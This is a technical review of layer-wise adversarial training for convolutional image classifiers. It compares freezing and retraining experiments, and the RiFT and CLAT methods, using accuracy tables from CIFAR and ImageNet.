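When the network was split before block 3, adversarially training the front 6% of the weights gave higher robust accuracy than adversarially training the other 94%. The front-trained network classified far fewer clean images correctly, but 57% of those stayed correct under attack, compared with 24% for the back-trained network and 58% for the network whose weights were all trained adversarially.

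Freezing slightly more of a clean-trained front made adversarial training fail altogether. Once the frozen part included the first two convolutional layers of block 3, the ResNet fell to random guessing. Bakiskan and colleagues think that the perturbation grows so much in the clean-trained layers that the later ones receive inputs they cannot learn from. They support this by measuring the perturbation's size relative to the signal after each layer $l$:

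$$\mathrm{PSR}_l = \frac{\lVert f_l(x) - f_l(x+\delta)\rVert_p}{\lVert f_l(x)\rVert_p}$$

Here $f_l(x)$ is the layer's output for the image $x$. This perturbation-to-signal ratio rises with depth in the clean-trained network but stays limited in the adversarially trained one. The difference between the networks grows fastest in the early layers and more slowly after that.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a layer's contribution when the attack succeeds on almost every image, so Bakiskan and colleagues also compared losses. With two classes, a network that gives the correct class a probability of 49% and one that gives it 1% are both wrong, but their losses are 0.7 and 4.6. In the ResNet, the loss under attack was 38.1 when all layers had clean training. It fell to 19.8 when the first layer and block 1 came from adversarial training, 10.7 when block 2 did too, and 6.8 when block 3 was added.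 The fully adversarially trained network had a loss of 1.6. The loss difference closely followed an exponential curve, so the first few layers accounted for much of the reduction.

Robust early layers are not enough by themselves. When Bakiskan and colleagues froze everything before block 4 after adversarial training and retrained the rest on clean images, robust accuracy was 29.3%. They also reset single layers of an adversarially trained ResNet and retrained them on clean images, and the loss of robustness bore little relation to the layer's size. Retraining the first convolutional layer, which has only 1,728 weights, cut robust accuracy to 14.1%, while retraining the last, which has 2.4 million, left it at 39.2%. In the VGG, retraining the second convolutional layer alone reduced robust accuracy from 42.5% to 2.1%. They ran each setting only once, but effects this large are unlikely to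 be noise.

A year earlier, *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (Siddiqui and Breuel, 2021) had reached a similar conclusion by resetting and retraining whole modules of two ResNets and two VGGs. On CIFAR-10, adversarial retraining of the early modules made a clean-trained network robust, but retraining only the late ones did not. Clean retraining of the first two modules removed an adversarially trained network's robustness while hardly changing its clean accuracy. Siddiqui and Breuel also tried every combination of modules in ResNet-18, and the early modules remained essential. When they moved the split between early and late layers one layer at a time, the first layer gave the largest gain, and the gains levelled off after about seven layers.

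However, their results depend on the data. Later modules mattered more on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images. On the full ImageNet, the middle modules of a ResNet-50 also mattered a lot. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that larger objects require features that cover more of the image, and that the early modules of a ResNet-50 have too few weights to provide robustness on ImageNet. They also trained on ImageNet with a one-step attack, which may partly explain the shift.

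### Resisting the attack and memorising the images

These experiments measure different quantities. Bakiskan and colleagues, like Siddiqui and Breuel, compare how robust a network is after different layers have had adversarial training. The work on RAT and FOMO measures robust overfitting. By the end of standard adversarial training, Ramkumar and colleagues' network had 92% robust accuracy on training images and 44% on test images. FOMO lowered robust accuracy on training images to 69% and raised it on test images to 56%.

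Early layers that let a perturbation grow would weaken the network on both training and test images, whereas late layers that memorise would help it on training images only. Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to excessive memorisation of one-hot labels, which give one class a probability of 100% and every other class zero. Memorising one image's label requires weights that respond to that image and few others. A first-layer filter is poorly suited to this because it processes a few pixels at a time and applies the same weights across every image. Late layers are more likely to memorise because they combine information from much larger areas and have far more weights in which to store exceptions. However, resetting a layer and watching the accuracy curves does not show directly where the network stores a particular image.

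Depth may also matter less than how much the network as a whole can change. Ramkumar and colleagues compared FOMO with subspace adversarial training, which restricts updates to a small set of directions in the space of all weights. On CIFAR-10, the subspace method's PGD-20 accuracy fell only from 52.8% to 52.3%, although its peak was 3.9 points below FOMO's. So a restriction can prevent most of the decline without targeting the late layers. However, blocks 3 and 4 hold 94% of the weights in a ResNet-18, so almost any limit on the total change will mainly limit the late layers.

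The late-layer explanation also applies only to robust overfitting. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* that in catastrophic overfitting, which affects one-step training, the early layers distort first and most.

### Which layers to freeze

When adversarial training starts from a clean-trained network, these results favour training the early layers and freezing some of the late ones. Bakiskan and colleagues froze the last two convolutional layers and the classifier, 42% of the ResNet's weights, at their clean-trained values without losing robustness. Robust accuracy was 48.6%, against 48.4% for the fully adversarial network, and clean accuracy was 83.2% against 84.0%. Freezing all of block 4 as well as the classifier lowered robust accuracy by 2.6 points and clean accuracy by 5.4 points. Keeping the clean-trained late layers therefore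 did not preserve clean accuracy, which is one of the main reasons for freezing layers of a clean-trained network. Part of the loss may come from resetting the earlier layers, which also complicates the results of CURE's block runs.

Freezing the early layers looks worse from the same starting point. With the first layer and block 1 frozen after clean training, the ResNet lost 5.3 points of robust accuracy and 1.0 point of clean accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with CURE's block experiment, in which training only blocks 2 and 3 beat full-parameter adversarial training. Overfitting may explain some of the difference. CURE's baseline declined during a long run. To avoid overfitting, Bakiskan and colleagues stopped training their ResNet five epochs after its only learning-rate cut.

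Because of that early stop, Bakiskan and colleagues' results also cannot show whether freezing block 4 prevents robust overfitting. If the late-layer account is right, it should, because only a quarter of the weights remain free and those are in the layers that seem to memorise least. Testing this would take a long run with both checkpoints, and a second run that freezes the same number of weights spread over all layers.

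If the network is already robust, its early layers limit the perturbation, and the main danger is that further training makes the late layers memorise. Freezing the late layers near the peak in robust accuracy should then prevent much of the decline that follows, and training only the late layers should reproduce it. But early stopping also prevents the decline, without any downside. Freezing is therefore worthwhile only if the early layers keep improving while the late layers are frozen. The closest test of this is FOMO's resets, which did not raise the peak.

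If an adversarially trained network is trained further on clean images, however, changing the early layers is riskier than changing the later ones, as the result for the first convolutional layer's 1,728 weights showed. When Bakiskan and colleagues retrained only the classifier of the adversarially trained ResNet on clean images, clean accuracy rose by 0.9 points and robust accuracy fell by 3.3. They started the classifier from random weights, so a smaller update might keep more of the robustness.

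These predictions all come from convolutional networks, mostly on CIFAR-10, and Siddiqui and Breuel's ImageNet results suggest that the best place to divide a network depends on the data. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, would allow a cleaner test. In the standard design, every transformer block has the same number of weights, so researchers could freeze either an early block or a late one and keep the trainable fraction the same. *SAFER* (2025) fine-tunes selected layers of vision transformers, but it selects them by the sharpness of the loss (how steeply it rises when the weights change slightly) rather than by depth.

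## RiFT: recovering clean accuracy by retraining one layer on clean images

Further training on clean images can destroy the robustness of an adversarially trained network, as Bakiskan and colleagues found when they retrained a ResNet's first layer. *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) looks for a layer where such training does little harm to robustness. Its method, RiFT, starts from an adversarially trained network, freezes all but one layer, and trains that layer only on clean images.

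RiFT raised clean accuracy by an average of 1.7 points with almost no change in robust accuracy. But clean accuracy rose about as much whichever layers were retrained, so the choice of layer matters mainly for robustness. Even the effect on robustness is hard to separate from the effect of RiFT's last step, which reverses part of the update.

### Module robust criticality

RiFT chooses its layer with a measure called module robust criticality (MRC), where "module" means a layer. A layer's criticality is the largest rise in robust loss that a limited change to its weights can cause:

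$$\mathrm{MRC}_i = \max_{\|\Delta\theta_i\| \,\le\, \rho\,\|\theta_i\|} R(\theta + \Delta\theta_i) - R(\theta)$$

Here $R$ is the loss on images under the worst allowed perturbation, $\theta_i$ is the weight vector of layer $i$, and $\Delta\theta_i$ is a change to only those weights. Zhu and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.1, so the change can be at most a tenth as long as the layer's weight vector. The limit is proportional because doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's can leave a network's outputs unchanged, yet under a fixed limit this rescaling would change the layers' scores.

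Computing this exactly would mean attacking the images again every time the weights move. Zhu and colleagues use a cheaper estimate:

1. Run a ten-step PGD attack on the original network once and keep the perturbed images.
2. Freeze every layer but one, and change that layer's weights to increase the loss on those images, for up to ten passes through the data.
3. If the change exceeds the limit, scale it back to the limit and stop.
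4. Record the rise in loss, restore the layer, and repeat from step 2 for the next one.

By their count, this takes about five forward and backward passes per layer, or 90 for ResNet-18. That is about as much computation as eight epochs of ten-step adversarial training. The estimate of each layer's importance to robustness will tend to be too low, because a new attack on the changed network could find more damaging perturbations.

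Each block of ResNet-18 has two residual units. A unit passes its input through two convolutional layers and adds the result back to the input. These are Zhu and colleagues' criticality scores for CIFAR-10:

| Block | Unit 1, first layer | Unit 1, second layer | Unit 2, first layer | Unit 2, second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 7.76 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.69 | 3.94 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 5.67 | 5.78 | 9.80 | 0.25 |
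| 4 | 6.83 | 11.19 | 12.94 | 0.23 |

The convolutional layer before the first block scores 0.12 and the classifier 0.19. The last layer of block 2 (layer2.1.conv2 in the code) has the lowest score, 0.09, and the worst change found for it lowered robust accuracy by 2.9 points. For layer4.1.conv1, which has the highest score, the drop was 53.0 points, nearly all of the network's robustness.

Criticality tends to rise with depth, but the last layer of every block scores low. The two layers of a block's second unit have the same number of weights, so size does not explain the low scores. The pattern extends to the other networks. Microsoft's code page for RiFT lists the chosen layer for three networks on three datasets, and all nine choices are the second layer of a residual unit. The page also recommends choosing a middle layer, so the score is not the only selection rule.

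The first convolutional layer has the second-lowest criticality score, although Bakiskan and colleagues lost most of a ResNet's robustness by retraining that layer. The results are compatible because Bakiskan and colleagues started the layer from random weights, while criticality measures only the effect of changes of up to 10%. A layer with a low score therefore tolerates small changes but may still be necessary for robustness.

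### Retraining and interpolation

Once Zhu and colleagues have ranked the layers, they train the least critical one on clean images for ten epochs, with a learning rate of 0.001 that falls tenfold after five. They keep the weights with the highest clean test accuracy, $\theta_{FT}$, and mix them with the original adversarially trained weights, $\theta_{AT}$:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{AT} + \alpha\,\theta_{FT}$$

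RiFT tries values of $\alpha$ in steps of 0.05. Among the mixtures whose robust accuracy is no more than 0.1 points below the original model's, it chooses the one with the highest clean accuracy.

Suppose that the layer has three weights, which retraining moves from $(0.50, -0.20, 0.10)$ to $(0.60, -0.25, 0.05)$. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the mixture keeps 80% of each change, which gives $(0.58, -0.24, 0.06)$. All other layers stay the same, since retraining never changed them. With these invented accuracies, RiFT would choose that mixture:

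| $\alpha$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Within 0.1 points of the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 81.5% | 53.6% | yes |
| 0.4 | 82.6% | 53.9% | yes |
| 0.8 | 83.4% | 53.6% | yes |
| 0.9 | 83.5% | 53.4% | no |
| 1 (fully retrained) | 83.6% | 53.1% | no |

Zhu and colleagues also prove a theorem about the retraining. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights that minimise the clean loss while the layer stays within the 10% limit. Then

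$$R(\theta^*) - R(\theta) \le \mathrm{MRC}_i$$

Because $\theta^*$ is one of the allowed changes, it cannot raise the robust loss by more than the worst allowed change does.

However, RiFT does not keep the retrained layer within this limit. In the example, the original weight vector has length 0.55 and retraining moves it by 0.12, or 22%. The chosen mixture is still 18% away from the original, so the theorem does not cover it. Zhu and colleagues omit the limit because they chose its size by experiment and better weights may lie outside it. They add that interpolation, which works like averaging two models, may also help both kinds of accuracy.

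Even inside the limit, the theorem allows the robust loss to rise by as much as the layer's criticality. This is weaker than the guarantee Zhu and colleagues describe, that fine-tuning the least critical layer will not reduce robustness. For layer2.1.conv2, the worst change found lowered robust accuracy by 2.9 points, nearly 30 times the drop RiFT accepts. RiFT relies on the check during interpolation, which measures robust accuracy directly, to keep it close to its original value.

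### Results on three networks

Zhu and colleagues tested RiFT on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of slightly larger images. They started from the checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy. They measured robust accuracy by running a ten-step PGD attack three times and taking the worst result. "Corrupted" in the table means accuracy on test images with 15 kinds of ordinary damage, such as noise, blur and fog.

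| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy | Corrupted | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 81.46% → 83.44% | 73.56% → 75.69% | 53.63% → 53.65% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 57.10% → 58.74% | 46.43% → 48.06% | 30.15% → 30.17% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 49.10% → 50.61% | 27.68% → 28.73% | 23.28% → 23.34% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 84.23% → 85.41% | 75.37% → 77.15% | 55.31% → 55.34% |
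| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 58.67% → 60.88% | 48.24% → 49.97% | 30.50% → 30.58% |
| ResNet-34, Tiny-ImageNet | 50.96% → 52.54% | 27.91% → 30.07% | 24.27% → 24.37% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 87.41% → 87.89% | 78.75% → 79.31% | 55.40% → 55.41% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 62.35% → 64.56% | 50.61% → 52.69% | 31.66% → 31.64% |
| WideResNet-34-10, Tiny-ImageNet | 52.78% → 55.31% | 31.81% → 33.86% | 26.07% → 26.17% |

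Clean accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images both rose by 1.7 points on average (the paper's abstract gives "around 1.5%"). These gains are averages over three runs, with standard deviations below 0.2 points. The tiny changes in robust accuracy are less informative, because RiFT selects a mixture that nearly preserves the original robust accuracy.

RiFT recovers only a small part of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues put the clean accuracy of a normally trained WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 at around 95%, so RiFT recovered about half a point of the nearly eight points lost. Gains were also small with some other adversarial training methods. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES gained 0.33 points of clean accuracy, and those trained with the three other methods they tried gained 0.37, 0.39 and 1.45 points.

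The robustness check uses only PGD, so RiFT could accept a network that is weaker against other attacks. Zhu and colleagues state that RiFT also works under AutoAttack but give no figures. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* provides some, using RiFT's official code:

| Network and training method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
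| ResNet-18, standard adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 85.04% → 85.57% | 49.12% → 50.79% | 44.28% → 46.21% |
| WideResNet-34-10, standard adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 87.57% → 87.85% | 51.58% → 52.32% | 48.18% → 48.74% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES, Tiny-ImageNet | 49.95% → 51.91% | 20.74% → 21.13% | 14.80% → 13.94% |

In the last row, robust accuracy rose under PGD-20 but fell by 0.9 points under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone would not have shown the drop.

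The first row is odd in the opposite way, because training one layer on clean images appears to have raised AutoAttack accuracy by 1.9 points and clean accuracy by only 0.5. The baseline and RiFT figures may come from different starting checkpoints. In the same comparison, RiFT lowered the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with another method, MART, from 57.9% to 56.2%. This should not happen if both results come from the same starting weights, because RiFT could choose a mixture very close to the original weights.

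### Layer choice or interpolation

Zhu and colleagues also retrained other parts of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 on clean images:

| Retrained part | Clean accuracy | Corrupted | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 81.46% | 73.56% | 53.63% |
| least critical layer (layer2.1.conv2) | 83.44% | 75.69% | 53.65% |
| two least critical layers | 83.41% | 75.61% | 52.47% |
| three least critical layers | 83.59% | 75.77% | 52.22% |
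| five least critical layers | 83.70% | 75.82% | 52.35% |
| classifier | 83.35% | 75.16% | 52.75% |
| most critical layer (layer4.1.conv1) | 83.36% | 75.42% | 52.48% |
| all layers | 83.56% | 75.48% | 52.66% |

Clean accuracy rose by 1.9 to 2.2 points in every case. Retraining the whole network raised it slightly more than RiFT did, so freezing did not produce the gain. At most, freezing prevented a loss of about one point of robust accuracy.

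The gains are so similar that they may have a common cause outside the retrained weights. That cause could be batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using running averages of their mean and variance. If those averages keep updating during retraining, they adapt to clean images even in layers with frozen weights. Updating only the averages would test this.

The table probably also overstates the benefit of choosing the right layer. The figures for layer2.1.conv2 are identical to RiFT's final result, which includes interpolation. All the other retrained networks lost more than the 0.1 points that RiFT allows, so they cannot have gone through the same selection. $\alpha$ was typically between 0.6 and 0.9, so interpolation usually reversed 10% to 40% of the update. A fair comparison would interpolate every network under the same rule before comparing clean accuracy, and would also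 include layer2.1.conv2 without interpolation.

Zhu and colleagues did plot the interpolation paths for four of these choices: layer2.1.conv2, layer4.1.conv1, the classifier and all layers. They report that only retraining layer2.1.conv2 preserved robustness, which rose by about 0.3 points early on the path, and that layer4.1.conv1 gave the worst trade-off. This is better evidence for choosing the layer carefully. On CIFAR-100, however, retraining the most critical layer could also improve both clean and robust accuracy. The least critical layer still gave the highest clean accuracy without a loss of robustness.

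A layer's criticality is a poor predictor of how much robustness is lost by retraining it. The most critical layer scores 68 times as high as the classifier, but retraining it lowered robust accuracy by 1.15 points, compared with 0.88 for the classifier. The score describes the most harmful direction in which the weights could move, and training on clean images doesn't necessarily move them that way. Retraining the two least critical layers was also worse for robustness than retraining the whole network. Zhu and colleagues point out that the score is calculated for one layer at a time, so it may not capture what happens when several change together. By their scores, the second layer in that pair is the network's first convolutional layer, which proved so important in Bakiskan and colleagues' experiments.

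The classifier result also supports a smaller update. Zhu and colleagues started from the classifier's existing weights, and they gained more clean accuracy and lost less robustness than Bakiskan and colleagues, who reset the classifier. However, the two studies used different networks and attacks.

Work that interpolated weights without selecting layers suggests that interpolation can account for some of RiFT's benefit. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) mixed the weights of a robust CIFAR-10 network with those of a copy fine-tuned against a different type of perturbation, and one mixture resisted the original type better than the original network did. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) interpolated between two small sets of added weights, one for clean images and one for perturbed ones, which allowed a smooth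 trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

The early rise in robustness may not depend on the layer either. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine Tuning* (2025) compared seven ways of fine-tuning pretrained models and found that with all of them, robustness and accuracy first improved together, then robustness declined. But those models were learning new tasks, so both measures had more room to rise at the start.

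### What RiFT leaves untested

RiFT addresses the loss of clean accuracy and does not test robust overfitting. Zhu and colleagues start from the best checkpoint, which avoids most of the overfitting, and then train on clean images for only ten epochs. Their results therefore cannot show whether freezing the same layers would keep robust accuracy from declining in a long adversarial training run.

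Later methods use layer scores differently. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) applies nearly the same measure as RiFT to pretrained models, but retrains several of the least critical layers on clean data, even though RiFT had poor results when retraining more than one. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT* (Gopal, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead adversarially trains the most critical layers. *SAFER* argues that methods such as RiFT choose layers less effectively in vision transformers.

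## CLAT: adversarially fine-tuning the most fragile layers of convolutional networks

CLAT (Criticality-Leveraged Adversarial Training) first trains a whole network adversarially, then finds the few layers that amplify perturbations most, freezes the rest, and trains those few to react less to perturbations. This is roughly the opposite of RiFT, which uses clean images to train the layer that matters least for robustness. Gopal and colleagues report about two points more robust accuracy and one or two points more clean accuracy than full-parameter adversarial training, with at most 5.2% of the weights trainable when the selective phase begins.

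CLAT's controls are more informative than those for CURE or RiFT, because in several of them training an equally small set of layers leaves the network less robust than full-parameter training does. The size of CLAT's gain is harder to judge, because some of the baseline results are unusually weak and others seem to come from tests with a slightly stronger attack.

### The criticality index

A perturbation to an image changes the output of every layer. Let $F_i(x)$ be the output of layer $i$ for the image $x$, written as a list of $N_i$ numbers. The layer's feature weakness is the largest change that an allowed perturbation can cause in that list, averaged over images and divided by the length of the list:

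$$W_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)\|_2\Big]$$

A high weakness need not be the layer's own fault, since its input may already have been badly distorted. The criticality index therefore divides the weakness after a layer by the weakness before it:

$$C_i = \frac{W_i}{W_{i-1}}, \qquad C_1 = W_1$$

Gopal and colleagues run a single PGD attack on the network's final output and reuse the perturbed images for every layer, because searching for each layer's worst perturbation separately would be slow. They then compute all the layers' scores from two forward passes, one with the clean images and one with the perturbed ones.

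For an invented network with three layers, the calculation might look like this:

| Layer | Number of outputs | Size of the change | Weakness | Criticality index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 16 | 3.2 | 0.20 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.30 | 1.5 |

Layer 2 makes the change four times as large, so CLAT would select it. The three indices multiply to 0.30, which is the weakness of the final output.

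Layer 3 has an index above 1 even though it shrinks the change from 3.2 to 1.2 and the typical change per output from 0.8 to 0.6. The index is high because the formula divides the length of a vector by its number of entries, but the length grows only with the square root of that number. For the same typical change per output, a layer therefore gets a higher score if it has fewer outputs than the layer before it. In a standard ResNet-18, the first layer of each of blocks 2, 3 and 4 halves the number of outputs, which raises its index by about 41%.

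The index also depends on the scale of each layer's output, a problem that Zhu and colleagues avoided in RiFT with a proportional limit. Multiplying the outputs of layer 1 by four and dividing the weights of layer 2 by four would not change the predictions, but it would lower the index of layer 2 to 1 and make layer 3 the most critical. Batch normalisation reduces this problem in CLAT by keeping outputs on a similar scale.

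"The layer before" also has a clear meaning only in a simple chain such as VGG-19. ResNets add earlier outputs back in through shortcuts, and in DenseNet-121 a layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers. These flaws in the formula matter less than how the index compares with other ways of choosing layers, because the index only has to find layers worth training.

The scores are at least stable. Gopal and colleagues repeated the selection more than 1,000 times per network with different random images, and the five highest-scoring layers changed in fewer than 5% of the trials. Batches of 10 and 100 images gave nearly the same layers.

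### The feature loss and the schedule

CLAT also replaces the loss function. If $S$ is the set of selected layers and $\theta_S$ their weights, it solves

$$\min_{\theta_S}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \sum_{i \in S} \|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)\|_2\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on clean images. The second, the feature loss, measures how far a perturbation can move the outputs of the selected layers. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The feature loss would be 3.2 in the invented network with layer 2 selected.

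CLAT uses the perturbation that most changes the selected layers' outputs, rather than the one that most increases the classification loss, as in ordinary adversarial training. Its loss in this phase has no term for classifying the perturbed image correctly. The loss resembles that of TRADES, but it penalises changes in the selected layers' outputs instead of changes in the prediction. The clean loss is essential because, without it, a layer could bring the feature loss to zero by producing the same output for every image.

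The main experiments follow this schedule:

1. Train all the weights for 50 epochs with ordinary adversarial training, using a ten-step PGD attack.
2. Compute the criticality index and select about 5% of the layers. This means one layer in ResNet-18 and VGG-19, two in WideResNet-34-10, three in ResNet-50, four in WideResNet-70-16 and five in DenseNet-121.
3. Freeze the other layers and train the selected ones for ten epochs with the new loss.
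4. Compute the index again, select new layers, and repeat until epoch 100.

Gopal and colleagues are inconsistent about how they divide epochs between ordinary training and CLAT. In the main text they describe 50 epochs of each, but in the appendix they describe 70 epochs of ordinary training and 30 of CLAT, and call 30 the best number.

Reselection changes the trainable layers considerably. In a 70-and-30 run, ResNet-50 trained layers 34, 41 and 48 first, then 48, 3 and 36, and finally 36, 2 and 40, for a total of seven different layers in 30 epochs. ResNet-18 trained layer 11 for 20 epochs and layer 4 for the last ten. In the standard layout, layer 11 is in block 3 and has about 590,000 weights, while layer 4 is in block 1 and has about 37,000, so the trainable fraction fell from 5.2% to 0.3%. In the other networks, CLAT changes a larger share of the weights over the whole run than it trains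 at any one time.

Freezing does not make an epoch faster. On DenseNet-121, an epoch took 69 seconds with CLAT and 67 with ordinary adversarial training. The feature attack could in principle skip the layers after the last selected one, but these timings show no such saving.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The trainable fractions below are for the layers selected at the start of the CLAT phase of training. Each arrow points from the value for ordinary adversarial training to the value for CLAT.

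| Network | Trainable fraction | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 3.1% | 80.05% → 81.03% | 58.15% → 60.60% | 47.56% → 49.91% |
| ResNet-50 | 3.4% | 81.38% → 83.78% | 56.35% → 59.54% | 46.22% → 49.45% |
| ResNet-18 | 5.2% | 81.46% → 83.89% | 53.63% → 55.37% | 40.48% → 42.86% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 2.7% | 87.41% → 88.97% | 55.40% → 57.11% | 51.50% → 52.88% |
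| WideResNet-70-16 | 3.0% | 93.27% → 93.56% | 71.07% → 72.25% | 54.32% → 57.64% |
| VGG-19 | 0.6% | 78.38% → 79.88% | 50.35% → 52.54% | 40.42% → 41.72% |

Clean accuracy rose by an average of 1.5 points, PGD accuracy by 2.1 and AutoAttack accuracy by 2.3. The clean and PGD figures match those in Gopal and colleagues' 2024 preprint. The published version corrects VGG-19's trainable fraction from 6.0% in the preprint to 0.6%. The number of PGD steps is unclear because the published version labels the same results PGD-20 in one table and PGD-10 in another.

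CLAT also improved networks first trained with other methods. Its largest gain came after a fast method that trains with a one-step attack, where it raised the PGD accuracy of a PreAct ResNet-18 from 45.6% to 52.1% and its clean accuracy from 81.5% to 84.5%. On ImageNet, three networks gained 2.5 to 3.7 points of PGD accuracy and 1.2 to 2.9 points of clean accuracy.

The comparison with LoRA shows that training few parameters does not by itself protect clean accuracy. On ResNet-18, LoRA reached 55.38% under PGD, within 0.01 points of CLAT, but only 76.57% on clean images, 7.3 points below CLAT and 4.9 below full-parameter training. On WideResNet-34-10, LoRA beat full-parameter training by 0.8 points under PGD, but its clean accuracy was 14.1 points lower. Gopal and colleagues cite a paper on domain adaptation for their version of LoRA, so they may not have used the best settings for adversarial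 training.

The CLAT paper's comparison with RiFT appears to contain a copying error. For WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100, it lists RiFT's clean accuracy as 62.35%, just below CLAT's 62.38%. But Zhu and colleagues reported 62.35% as the accuracy before applying RiFT and 64.56% as the accuracy after. On those figures, RiFT is 2.2 points more accurate on clean images, and CLAT is 0.4 points more robust. Elsewhere, the clean accuracies for a fine-tuning method called TWINS match LoRA's on both CIFAR datasets, and those for TWINS with CLAT match RiFT's. Some of these entries are probably in the wrong rows.

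### Random, fixed and least critical layers

CLAT differs from ordinary adversarial training in its trainable fraction, its choice of layers, its reselection and its loss. Gopal and colleagues tested the first three by changing which layers they trained. The table gives PGD accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Layers trained | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
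| all, ordinary adversarial training | 58.15% / 47.56% | 56.35% / 46.22% | 53.63% / 40.48% |
| most critical, reselected (CLAT) | 60.60% / 49.91% | 59.54% / 49.45% | 55.37% / 42.86% |
| most critical, fixed | 57.01% / 47.12% | 54.22% / 46.08% | – |
| least critical | 59.25% / 48.81% | 57.01% / 47.10% | 54.01% / 40.91% |
| random, changing during training | 51.35% / 39.81% | 51.44% / 40.29% | 51.03% / 33.50% |

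Fine-tuning randomly chosen layers worked much worse than full-parameter training. On ResNet-18, AutoAttack accuracy fell to 33.50%, 7.0 points below the baseline, and clean accuracy fell from 81.46% to 78.02%. This suggests that freezing most of a network is not enough on its own to improve robustness.

Keeping the same critical layers throughout also removed the advantage. ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD dropped to 54.22%, 2.1 points below full-parameter training and 5.3 below CLAT. Under AutoAttack, the fixed networks were only 0.1 and 0.4 points below the baseline, so it is safer to conclude that they gained nothing than that they were harmed. Gopal and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. If they are right, even a network with about 3% of its weights trainable can overfit, which is evidence against the idea that freezing works by limiting the capacity to memorise. The trained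 layers may also have little left to gain after ten epochs, while other fragile layers remain unchanged.

Training the least critical layers with CLAT's loss also beat the baseline on all three networks, by 0.4 to 1.3 points, which is harder to explain. This was about half of CLAT's gain on DenseNet-121 and about a fifth to a quarter on the two ResNets, so part of the improvement does not depend on finding the most critical layers.

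Training random layers worked far worse than training either the most or the least critical ones, though it would have landed between them if robustness simply increased with the criticality of the trained layers. Layers with middling scores might be the worst to train, but nothing else in the experiments suggests this. The runs may also have differed in tuning, since Gopal and colleagues chose the best number of layers separately for the most and least critical selections but do not say they did so for the random one. A random choice also does not keep the trainable fraction constant, because the layers of a ResNet-18 differ so much in size. A better control would match the number of weights and report several random draws.

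Comparing the most and least critical layers is therefore the better test of the index. Training the most critical layers gave accuracy 1.4 to 2.5 points higher under PGD and 1.1 to 2.4 points higher under AutoAttack than training the least critical ones, which suggests that the index finds better layers to train.

CLAT also beats the controls on CIFAR-100, but the reported results contain errors. For ResNet-18, the CLAT results in the random-layer comparison are identical to VGG-19's results elsewhere, so that row probably belongs to VGG-19. For DenseNet-121, accuracy under PGD is 30.34% with fixed layers and 33.23% with CLAT in one comparison, but 39.45% and 44.12% in another.

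### How many layers to train

Gopal and colleagues also varied the number of selected layers, from one to the whole network. Robust accuracy rose with the first few layers and then fell as they added more. Clean accuracy peaked at the same number of layers. CLAT outperformed an early-stopped baseline with up to 10% of the layers selected, which is at most two layers in a ResNet-18.

The CLAT paper suggests that extra layers give the network more flexibility at first but later draw training away from the layers that need it most. A more specific explanation is that the feature loss adds up the changes in all the selected layers without dividing by each layer's number of outputs, so layers with large outputs can dominate the sum. All the layers also share a single perturbation, and the one that produces the largest total change may barely affect some of them.

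This curve is the best evidence that training fewer layers itself helps, because it varies the number of trainable layers while keeping the loss function the same. A small budget helps when training uses CLAT's loss and keeps reselecting the most critical layers. But training the same number of layers gives no gain if they are chosen at random or the selection stays fixed, so the budget alone cannot explain the improvement.

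Gopal and colleagues report no experiment that trains CLAT's selected layers with the ordinary adversarial loss alone, so it is unclear whether those layers need the feature loss. They list the balance between the two losses, $\lambda$, as a setting, but describe tuning only the number of layers, the number of epochs and the time between selections.

### How strong the baseline is

The ResNet-18 baseline of 40.48% under AutoAttack is low compared with the 44.63% that Gowda and colleagues list for standard adversarial training of the same architecture. They also list 42.46% for an overfitted PreAct ResNet-18, a similar network whose best checkpoint reached 48.21%. CLAT's 42.86% is close to the overfitted result and more than five points below the best checkpoint.

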